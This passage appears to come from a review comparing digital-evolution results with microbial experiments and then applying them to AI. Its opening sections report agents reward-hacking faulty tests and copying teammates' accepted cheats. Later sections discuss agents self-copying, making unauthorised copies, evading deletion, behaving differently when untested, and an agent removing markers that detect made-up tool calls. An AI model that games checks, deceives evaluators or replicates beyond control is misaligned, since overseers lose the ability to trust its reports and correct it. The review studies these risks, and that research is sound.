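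*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of imitation. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it took part in. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer for that test. Vaid told the agents not to do this and to report any task they could not complete.

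Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Others worked in teams with a shared record, which showed each member's code from the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, 33 per cent of team members cheated, even though the record was still empty and there was nothing to imitate. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, but only 4 of 68 team members with an empty record cheated without it.

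In a further experiment, Vaid controlled the contents of the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1, and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. Exposure therefore caused much of the cheating, although the increase for gpt-5.6-luna was smaller than the comparison between 4 and 94 per cent suggests.

Agents seem to have learned both how to cheat and whether the system would tolerate it. They could learn how to pass the test even from a rejected cheat. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that were then shown these cheats also cheated. Acceptance made copying more likely. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised reduced cheating from 96 to 68 per cent.

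Vaid then placed a single cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours but no labels. Cheating rose from 11 per cent of agents in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the rest 2 per cent. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, only 12 per cent of agents cheated after three rounds. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate experiment with teams, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning if the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if it had no label.

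This spread did not involve selection among agents, because the models' weights were fixed and no agent reproduced. The tendency to cheat also passed poorly to new agents. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated in 39 per cent of cases if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if it had not.

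One can treat the cheat, rather than the agent, as the thing that replicates. The acceptance label then works somewhat like selection, because agents copied accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. But cumulative evolution would also require variants of the cheat to compete and improve over many rounds, and Vaid's experiments followed its spread for only a few.

Training still affected whether agents imitated at all. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This may not hold for other tasks or versions. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

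## Do the findings hold in living organisms?

Biologists have used viruses and bacteria to test findings from digital evolution about robustness, the influence of history and the effects of parasites. Both reproduce quickly, and researchers can keep many populations under the same conditions.

### Robust viruses and viroids

In the Avida experiment on survival of the flattest, slow but robust genotypes beat faster ones at high mutation rates. There was little biological evidence to compare this result with when it was published. *A Role for Selection in the Evolution of Genetic Robustness* (2005) notes that most evidence that selection produces robustness still came from theory and digital organisms.

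Codoñer and colleagues tested the idea in 2006 with viroids, plant pathogens made of a short piece of RNA with no genes for proteins. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes their comparison of two species. One multiplied faster, but mutations were more likely to change the shape its RNA folds into. It did better in ordinary plants, while the slower, more robust species had the advantage in plants exposed to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) wrote more cautiously that the slow species can improve its fitness relative to the fast one. The two species also differ in other ways, so the light might have harmed one more than the other for reasons unrelated to robustness.

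Sanjuán and colleagues reduced this problem by using two populations of the same virus, vesicular stomatitis virus, whose genomes differed at 54 positions. They let both populations adapt to the same hamster cells for about 100 generations, then measured the fitness of 1,000 viruses from each. Population A contained the fittest viruses but also many very unfit ones, while most viruses in population B had intermediate fitness.

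To measure robustness directly, the researchers grew 24 lines from each population for about 25 generations, starting each round of growth from a randomly chosen virus. This gave selection little chance to remove harmful mutations. The last row of the table shows the product of the two estimates above it.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful mutations per genome per generation | 0.062 | 0.112 |
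| Average loss of fitness from each | 44% | 6% |
| Approximate loss of fitness per generation | 2.7% | 0.7% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance, but the difference in the second is too large for that. B was therefore robust because its harmful mutations did less damage, not because it had fewer of them.

When the two populations competed in the same cells, A won. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a drug that causes mutations, and B won at doses above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second drug also improved B's performance relative to A. Sanjuán and colleagues checked whether B was simply better at keeping 5-fluorouracil out of its genome, but B carried more mutations than A after treatment.

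This is good evidence that the reversal seen in Avida can happen in a virus, but it does not show how long B's advantage would last. Kimura and Maruyama's result implies that milder mutations make no difference in the long run, because selection removes them more slowly and more of them accumulate. The competitions lasted no more than about two days, so B may have won partly because its new mutations had not had time to build up. The experiment also does not confirm the mutation rates at which the reversal occurred in Avida, because the researchers varied a drug's dose and did not measure the number of mutations per genome at the point of reversal.

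This experiment also did not test whether a high mutation rate makes a population evolve robustness, because A and B already differed when the competitions began. Montville, Froissart and colleagues (2005), in *Evolution of Mutational Robustness in an RNA Virus*, came closer to testing this with a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. When several phages infect one cell, a working gene in one can make up for a damaged gene in another. Montville and colleagues therefore predicted that selection for robustness would be weaker where phages often shared cells, and compared phages that had evolved with high and low levels of shared infection. Sanjuán and colleagues describe the evidence from this phage as indirect.

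Robustness also gives only limited protection against mutation. *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* uses a model of replicating RNA to argue that a population cannot evolve enough robustness to survive a large rise in its mutation rate. This fits an experiment in which populations of another virus grew with a low dose of the mutagen 5-fluorouracil, then all died out when researchers raised the dose fivefold.

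### Lenski's bacteria

In 1988, Richard Lenski, who also worked on the EQU experiment in Avida, started the best-known test of whether evolution repeats itself. He founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day, researchers move 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask, where the bacteria grow until they run out of glucose. The researchers freeze a sample of each population every 500 generations so they can later revive ancestors and let them evolve again.

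The 12 populations have evolved in broadly similar ways. The 2018 review by Blount and colleagues reports that all of them grow much faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Mutations have often spread in the same genes, but rarely the same mutations. This resembles Avida, where different populations evolved EQU with very different code. The bacteria have also kept improving for longer than many biologists would have expected. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, all 12 were still adapting after 61,500 generations. By contrast, Ray's replicators in Tierra sometimes reached a design that longer runs did not significantly improve.

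The clearest case of contingency in Lenski's experiment involves citrate, which is far more abundant in the flasks than glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. One population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,000 generations, while the other 11 still had not after more than 65,000. Either an extremely rare mutation happened to occur in that population, or earlier mutations had made the ability easier to evolve.

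In 2008 Zachary Blount and colleagues reported an experiment that could distinguish these explanations. They revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, bacteria from any period should have been equally likely to evolve the ability to use citrate. According to *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012), 13 of the 270 clones tested in this experiment produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants. All 13 came from generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's history had made the ability more likely to evolve.

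Blount and Barrick's team then sequenced bacteria from throughout that history. By generation 20,000, the population had split into three coexisting lineages. In the lineage that later evolved to use citrate, 8 of the 37 clones tested had produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lineages. The team inferred that at least two earlier mutations had helped, one before the lineages split and another in the lineage that later used citrate.

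The bacteria first became able to use citrate through a mutation thatturned on a gene they already had. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. The mutation copied a stretch of DNA containing this gene and put one copy next to a switch that works in oxygen. At first the new ability was too weak to help much. Extra copies of the active gene made it much stronger, and citrate users were taking over the population by generation 33,000.

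### Why citrate use took so long

Later work complicated the idea that the ancestor simply lacked the necessary mutations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted one active copy of the citrate gene into bacteria from different periods. The added copy increased the original ancestor's fitness by about 1 per cent, which was close to the smallest difference they could detect. It increased fitness by about 2.4 per cent in the genetic background where citrate use had evolved.

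Leon and colleagues argue that a citrate user could have appeared early but would have lost to competitors with mutations that improved growth on glucose. Some of those mutations then made the citrate gene harmful. Of 23 other clones from the population's history, 11 became less fit when they received the gene, 5 of them by more than 20 per cent. Further mutations made the gene useful again, and by then adaptation to glucose had slowed enough for a weak citrate user to survive and improve.

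Covert found a similar obstacle in Avida, where an improvement in an organism's copying speed made EQU very hard to evolve. In both cases, selection favoured an immediate gain that blocked a larger one, at least for a time. But EQU multiplied merit by 32 when it first appeared, whereas the first citrate mutation raised fitness by only a few per cent. This difference may help explain why EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations and citrate use in 1 of 12.

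How contingent an outcome is also depends on the conditions. A later study, cited in the 2018 review, found additional citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, but only under prolonged and intense selection for that ability. Citrate use is therefore difficult to evolve in Lenski's flasks, but it can evolve more than once.

Selection can also erase the effects of history in bacteria, as it did in some of the Avida experiments. Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each of Lenski's 12 populations after 2,000 generations and used each to found three new populations, which grew on maltose, another sugar, for 1,000 generations. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but their descendants soon became much more alike. Across the 51 laboratory studies in the 2018 review, populations were generally more alike in fitness than in genes. The review also suggests that selection is less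 able to make populations alike after they have evolved separately for longer, which agrees with what Bundy and colleagues found in Avida.

### Bacteria and phages

In Avida, parasites increased the diversity of their hosts and led them to evolve the ability to perform harder tasks. To find out whether coevolution has similar effects in living things, researchers have to compare it with a case in which one side cannot evolve. In *Antagonistic coevolution accelerates molecular evolution*, Paterson and colleagues did this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage.

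*What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes an experiment with two treatments. In one, researchers transferred 1 per cent of a mixed culture of phages and bacteria to a new flask every 48 hours, so both could evolve. In the other, they separated the phages from the bacteria at each transfer and gave the phages fresh bacteria from the frozen ancestral stock. The phages' genomes changed much faster when the bacteria could evolve too, and replicate phage populations diverged more from one another. The fastest changes were in genes involved in infection.

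*Ongoing Phenotypic and Genomic Changes in Experimental Coevolution of RNA Bacteriophage Qβ and Escherichia coli* reports a similar result for another phage. Qβ phages that coevolved with *E. coli* accumulated genetic changes 3.4 times as fast as those that faced an unchanging host.

These experiments support the general claim that coevolution speeds up and diversifies evolution, but they kept the host fixed and measured the parasite, whereas the Avida experiments mainly measured hosts. Betts, Gray and colleagues found in *High parasite diversity accelerates host adaptation and diversification* that host bacteria evolved faster when they faced a greater variety of phages, and that mutations giving resistance to many phages spread through the population. This is broadly consistent with the explanation for why hosts in Avida evolved to perform harder tasks, which also depended on the variety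 of parasites.

But more varied parasites do not always have this effect. Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022), in *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, compared bacteria that evolved with one phage genotype to bacteria that evolved with two, and concluded that greater phage diversity limited the arms race.

Many early experiments with bacteria and phages also did not produce the continuing arms races seen in Avida. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that the arms races usually ended after half a cycle to one and a half cycles, where in a full cycle the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages overcome it. The bacteria typically changed the surface molecules that the phages attached to, and the phages could not adapt. Lenski and Bruce Levin argued that bacteria have more ways to evolve resistance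 than phages have to overcome it.

Avida's rules made such an escape much harder because hosts had to perform a task to reproduce, and parasites could evolve to exploit that task. This rule probably accounts for more of the difference between Avida and these bacteria than the use of computer code instead of DNA does.

These experiments largely leave untested the most striking claim from Avida, that parasites lead hosts to evolve more complex functions, because faster genetic change is not the same as greater complexity. The closest case in the 2018 review is phage λ, which evolved to enter *E. coli* through a different surface molecule, but only after certain mutations had occurred in the bacteria. Coevolution can therefore help produce a new ability, although here the parasite gained it rather than the host.

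### Does it matter that people designed Avida?

Robert Pennock, a philosopher who worked on the EQU experiment, argues that Avida can serve as a test of evolutionary theory in its own right. He bases his view that Avida can be both a simulation and an instance of evolution on the account of simulation in *Models, simulations, instantiations, and evidence*. On that account, a simulation always captures at least one relevant property of its target and leaves out at least one other. Avida leaves out the chemistry of bacteria, so it only simulates their evolution, but it has everything that evolution requires.

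According to The New Atlantis, Pennock finds it increasingly hard to doubt that digital organisms are alive. His argument about evolution doesn't depend on this, since the definition of evolution doesn't require replicators to be alive.

The main objection is that people designed too much of Avida for its results to be evidence about nature. They chose the instruction set, the rewards and what counts as an individual.

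- **The instruction set** determines what a mutation can do. If Avida's language makes useful changes unusually common or rare, evolution in Avida will be unusually easy or hard.
- **The rewards** determine which intermediate stages are useful and by how much.
- **The individuals** are defined by the software, so Avida cannot explain how individuals first arose.

Biologists also choose the conditions of their experiments, and their bacteria still evolve. Lenski chose the glucose and the daily transfers. The citrate was also there because of a human decision. Leon and colleagues trace it to a 1950 recipe, in which it made penicillin more lethal to bacteria. But Lenski did not decide how much the first citrate mutation would help. That depended on the bacteria's genes and chemistry, whereas Avida's designers wrote the value of EQU into a table.

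The objection therefore weakens inferences from Avida to nature, but it does not show that evolution in Avida is unreal. Huneman makes the related point that a model cannot be fully precise, realistic and general at once. Avida's simple rules give precise results but make it less realistic.

### Why a second substrate helps

Running Avida again can show that a result was not due to luck, but every run uses the same instruction set. If a peculiarity of that instruction set causes the result, further runs will keep producing it. A virus does not share the peculiarity, so a similar result in a virus is much better evidence that the cause is more general.

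Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a result reflects a general feature of selection or a quirk of Avida. More runs of Avida would give the same result in either case, so they would leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose that a virus has an 80 per cent chance of showing the effect if it is general, and a 20 per cent chance if the Avida result was a quirk. If the virus does show it, the probability that the effect is general becomes:

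(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why one test in a different material can be worth more than many repetitions in the same one. *Introduction to Digital Evolution* recommends comparing very different systems for this reason.

The comparison is most convincing for robustness, because the Avida result came first and biologists then tested it in viroids and viruses. For contingency, biology partly influenced the digital work, since Travisano and colleagues developed their method with bacteria before others used it on digital organisms. The agreement on contingency is still useful, but it does not show a digital experiment predicting a biological one.

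The digital organisms in the robustness and history experiments reproduced asexually, as do Lenski's bacteria, and researchers kept both in simple, controlled environments. The agreement between their results is therefore weaker evidence about species that reproduce sexually or live in changing conditions.

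## How far do the findings carry over to AI models and agents?

Like bacteria and viruses, digital organisms copy themselves and mutate at random, and both traits matter for evolution. Most AI systems have neither trait, because people decide which models to copy and most changes to a model or an agent are attempts to improve it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether Tierra's parasites and cheaters are a warning about AI.

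### Natural selection or domestication?

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favour AIs over humans. He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, differential fitness and inheritance), which are close to Dennett's. AI systems meet these conditions because there are many of them, they differ in fitness, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Hendrycks expected competing companies and governments to hand more decisions to the most effective agents, and thought those agents would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. He doubted that altruism would prevent this, because in nature it evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives.

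In their 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusion. The conditions also hold when a breeder decides which animals reproduce. Many dogs are meek because people killed the aggressive ones or kept them from breeding. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses the criteria.

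Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is domesticated, because people control its reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. Domesticated does not mean safe, they add, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also argue that commercial competition does not have to make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete partly on safety, and flying has become much safer. They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. But they point out that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

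The philosophers agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could evolve the drives he feared in one scenario, where they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money.

This reply shows that selfishness does not follow from Lewontin's conditions. It is less reassuring about domesticated AI, because breeders get whatever passes their tests, which may not be what they want.

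### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). Its abstract defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. The paper describes two ways this could happen.

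In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control reproduction. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives some of the paper's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt evolve instructions for language models. AutoML-Zero evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

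Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think this scenario is less likely to end in catastrophe, but they expect control to weaken. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they reason that farmers select for traits that do not help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people.

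In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the selection criteria, and whatever persists and spreads becomes more common. The paper predicts cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, and cites Tierra and Avida as evidence. AI systems could manipulate people without human-level intelligence, as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals. They could also do harm without hostile aims, as cyanobacteria did when they changed the atmosphere and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for earlier organisms.

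The digital experiments do not support the abstract's claim that selfish replication "reliably" produces such behaviour, even in very simple systems. Parasites were common in Tierra, but Ray reported some later stages in only some runs. Avida's default rules prevent parasites like Tierra's, and theft stayed rare in most versions of the Z80 soup.

The paper mainly proposes keeping AI replication under central human control. A person would have to approve any attempt by an AI system to deploy or host itself. Developers would record and review the origins of merged models and of adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that change a model's behaviour. Routine tests would make deception a disadvantage. The paper also calls for licences, staged releases and audits.

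The paper argues that control must be complete, because imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose each sweep by a security team deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies of a self-replicating program, but one copy in a million can evade deletion. If the program does not regrow between sweeps, three sweeps would reduce a million ordinary copies to about one, so about half of the survivors could evade deletion. A population of 1,000 copies would probably contain no such variant, and three sweeps would almost certainly destroy the whole population. Imperfect control can therefore work if it acts early enough.

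The paper also suggests that evolvable AI could become a major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) presents a more skeptical view, because the trends it cites, such as growing complexity, also occur in ordinary evolution.

### The argument over how close this is

*Evolvable AI* objected that Boudry and Friederich assumed central control. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. A company might select a model for obedience, while a platform might select that model's descendants for holding users' attention and criminals might select them for attacking computers.

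Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people bred dogs and medieval crops without central direction, and their varied preferences made it less likely that everything would evolve in one direction. This is a good reply as long as preferences vary. If most platforms reward attention, having many of them gives little protection.

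Boudry also pointed out that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. That comparison is weak because a chess program can act only on the board, whereas developers now select agents for their ability to write code and use computers.

In July 2026 PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's argument as a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. It agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but called the April paper's assessment of how close this was "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, made four main points:

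- The possible harm is so serious that governments should act before they are certain of the risk.
- Breeders of complex AI can judge only its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.
- Deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation.
- AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

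Boudry responded again in the essay *What Does AI Want?*, objecting that precaution also does harm, such as the deaths from air pollution that followed from opposition to nuclear power. Boudry also repeated that breeders had always judged animals by appearance and behaviour.

The point about rare failures is stronger than this comparison with animals suggests, because developers can run the same flawed model in many places at once, whereas a dog with a hidden flaw is only one animal. If an AI model fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but ten million uses after release would produce about 100.

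The evidence of self-copying also weakens the claim that AI is fully domesticated. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April paper had described known agents as unable to fully replicate themselves. But copying is only one condition for evolution. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying did not evolve, but argue that it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest making this dispute more concrete by checking whether agents can start new copies, whether changes persist, what produces variation, what selects among variants and what the agents can reach outside their own system. They would also prohibit agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. By these criteria, the Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, but human-written software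 selects which agents reproduce. The agents in Vaid's experiments copied one another's cheating but had no offspring.

### Comparing the conditions

The differences between digital organisms and AI depend on how people use the AI. The last column of this table describes a mostly hypothetical case.

| | Tierra and Avida | AI that developers improve by selection | AI agents that copy themselves without supervision |
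|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the copies? | The organism's own code | Developers or their software | The agents |
| How faithful are they? | Random errors are common | Usually exact, apart from intended changes | Usually exact, unless agents edit them |
| What produces variation? | Blind mutation | Mostly people and language models | Agents' edits, and possibly errors |
| What is scarce? | Memory or space, and CPU time | Developers' approval, high scores and computing power | Accessible computers, money and chances to avoid deletion |
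| Who can read or run whose code? | Neighbours in Tierra, nobody by default in Avida | Whoever the developer allows | Any agent that gains access |
| How many generations? | Often thousands | Often tens or hundreds of rounds | Unknown |

AI systems could evolve a lot in few generations, because a language model can make a useful change in one round that random mutation might take thousands of generations to find. The 80 rounds in the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run are therefore not directly comparable to the roughly 15,900 generations in the EQU experiment.

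### When variation has a direction

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a simple mathematical model to estimate how much difference this makes. In each generation, individuals choose one of two actions, and only those that choose the successful one leave offspring. Everyone faces the same conditions, so a lineage that always chooses the same action eventually dies out. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. If the first action succeeds with probability p and a share f of the population chooses it, the growth lost per generation is:

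lost growth = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting. In their main example, the first action's success rate has risen from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage whose behaviour already suits the new conditions. The rest still choose the first action 40 per cent of the time, which reduces their growth by about 8 per cent per generation.

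| Kind of evolution | What changes | Generations needed to remove 99% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better lineage becomes more common | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, and its offspring inherit a tenth of the remaining improvement each generation | 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, the other lineage tries a variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |

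Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better lineage is rare. Given its growth advantage, it would take roughly 114 generations to make up a large share of the population. With inherited learning, the existing majority can improve without waiting for a rare lineage to replace it.

Lo and Zhao build part of this result into their model, because learning and search always move towards the target. If learning closed less than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, Darwinian evolution would be faster than Lamarckian in the long run. The model shows how large the advantage of directed variation can be, but it does not measure how well real language models find improvements.

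Directed variation also changes what selection can produce. In Avida, populations never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler tasks. A language model can write many related instructions at once, so the intermediate steps may not all need to be useful. Even when the steps towards an ability bring no benefit, we therefore can't safely predict that AI cannot acquire it.

AI developers can also copy an improvement from one system into another. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare this to bacteria exchanging genes for antibiotic resistance, and expect it to speed up evolution. Boudry and Friederich argue that it makes AI less Darwinian because it mixes lines of descent. Both can be right, since systems may adapt faster while competition between lineages explains less of the adaptation.

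### Findings that need only selection on a flawed measure

The finding about exploited tests carries over most directly. Exploitation requires a score that differs from what people want and variants that take advantage of the difference. Both were present when the Darwin Gödel Machine favoured an agent that had removed the markers used to detect made-up tool calls. The agents did not need to escape or control their own replication to exploit the score.

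Directed variation can make this problem worse. In another version of Lo and Zhao's model, the evaluator has the wrong target, and more search only brings behaviour to that target faster. If the evaluator treats 55 per cent as the best share for the first action when the true best is 60, the score keeps improving, but about 0.5 per cent of growth per generation is still lost.

The lineage with the right behaviour still takes over eventually, because reproduction in the model depends on real outcomes. But its advantage is now so small that it would take about 1,800 generations to grow from one individual in 10,000 to a large share of the population. Selection on real outcomes can therefore be very slow to remove an error left by an almost correct score. If developers use the same flawed score to decide which agents to copy, even this slow correction may not happen.

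Ofria's organisms evolved to hide their replication rate without any earlier tendency to deceive, so a breeder's test can select for passing the test and behaving differently elsewhere. This bears on Boudry and Friederich's argument that deception cannot explain how selfishness arises, because an AI that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. It also bears on Boudry's further claim that deceiving someone does nothing for a deployed language model's future propagation.

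Boudry is right that developers select against deceptive behaviour when they notice it and retrain the model, but this doesn't work for deception they miss. Ofria could measure replication outside the test as well as in it, and AI developers need a similarly independent way to see how a system behaves when no one is testing it.

Novelty can also run out without autonomous replication. In Avida, progress slowed when organisms ran out of rewarded tasks. An AI system that improves itself on a fixed set of problems is in much the same situation, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops level off quickly. Some may do so because the benchmark is saturated, but a loop can also stop improving because its model stops generating good ideas.

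The way AI systems reproduce may also narrow the search. Jha and colleagues note that modern AI usually treats replication as an outside update rather than an action that uses the agent's resources. Cicala and colleagues found a narrower range of routes to each solution when copying was built in. The difference remained at every mutation rate they tested, so extra random variation does not explain it.

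None of this implies that AI progress as a whole will stop. People keep adding new problems, data and computing power from outside any one loop, while Tierra had no comparable source of new opportunities.

### Robustness depends on how often changes break things

Survival of the flattest occurs only when harmful changes are frequent, whoever makes the copies. Computers normally copy model weights exactly, so copying alone would not favor a robust model over a fragile one. Fine-tuning models, merging them or rewriting an agent's code could favor the robust one if these changes often damaged the result.

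Suppose a language model edits copies of agents to make new ones, and the system chooses agent A as a parent 20 per cent more often than agent B. If 40 per cent of A's edited copies fail and 10 per cent of B's do, A leaves 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 working descendants for every 0.9 that B leaves, so B, the more robust agent, becomes more common. With a better language model making the edits, the failure rates might fall to 4 and 1 per cent. A would then leave 1.15 working descendants for every 0.99 that B leaves, so A would become more common instead. Directed variation therefore weakens selection for robustness if the language model can avoid harmful edits.

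The findings on robustness concern only whether an agent keeps working after someone changes its code or weights. They don't cover its ability to handle unfamiliar questions, though AI researchers call that robustness too.

### Findings that depend on competing replicators

Parasites evolved in Tierra because organisms could reproduce with less processor time by using their neighbours' copying code. Present AI agents often share files and tools, but parasites in this sense would evolve only if agents also left more descendants by exploiting others. The Darwin Gödel Machine prevents one simple form of parasitism by keeping only agents that can still edit code, while separate software manages reproduction.

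This finding would become much more relevant if agents copied themselves across computers, modified the copies and competed for computing time. Some might then reproduce by using tools, stolen passwords or computing accounts that other agents had obtained. Avida's memory protection suggests that agents would be less likely to evolve this behaviour if they could not reach one another's resources.

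Boudry thinks that even feral AI would probably end in a continuing arms race, because parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. Avida's host-parasite populations support that view, but in the RNA simulations, parasites destroyed whole populations when replicators depended on one another and mixed freely. Parasites that killed off their only host would also have died with it, so we see few of them. Feral AI would, however, depend on computers that people maintain, which gives people a way to limit its spread that did not exist in those simulations.

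Whether cooperation evolves depends on who benefits from it and who leaves descendants. If every agent runs an identical copy of one model, there are no inherited differences in the model to affect which agents succeed. In a population with several models, selection could, under Hamilton's rule, favour copies that recognised and helped one another. The recognition would have to be hard to exploit, as the green-beard experiments showed.

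Such cooperation may not extend to people. Johnson and colleagues' organisms evolved to spare relatives and kill competitors. Under domestication, helping people can spread because people copy the systems that help them. But if agents controlled their own replication, helping people would spread only where it led to more copies of those agents.
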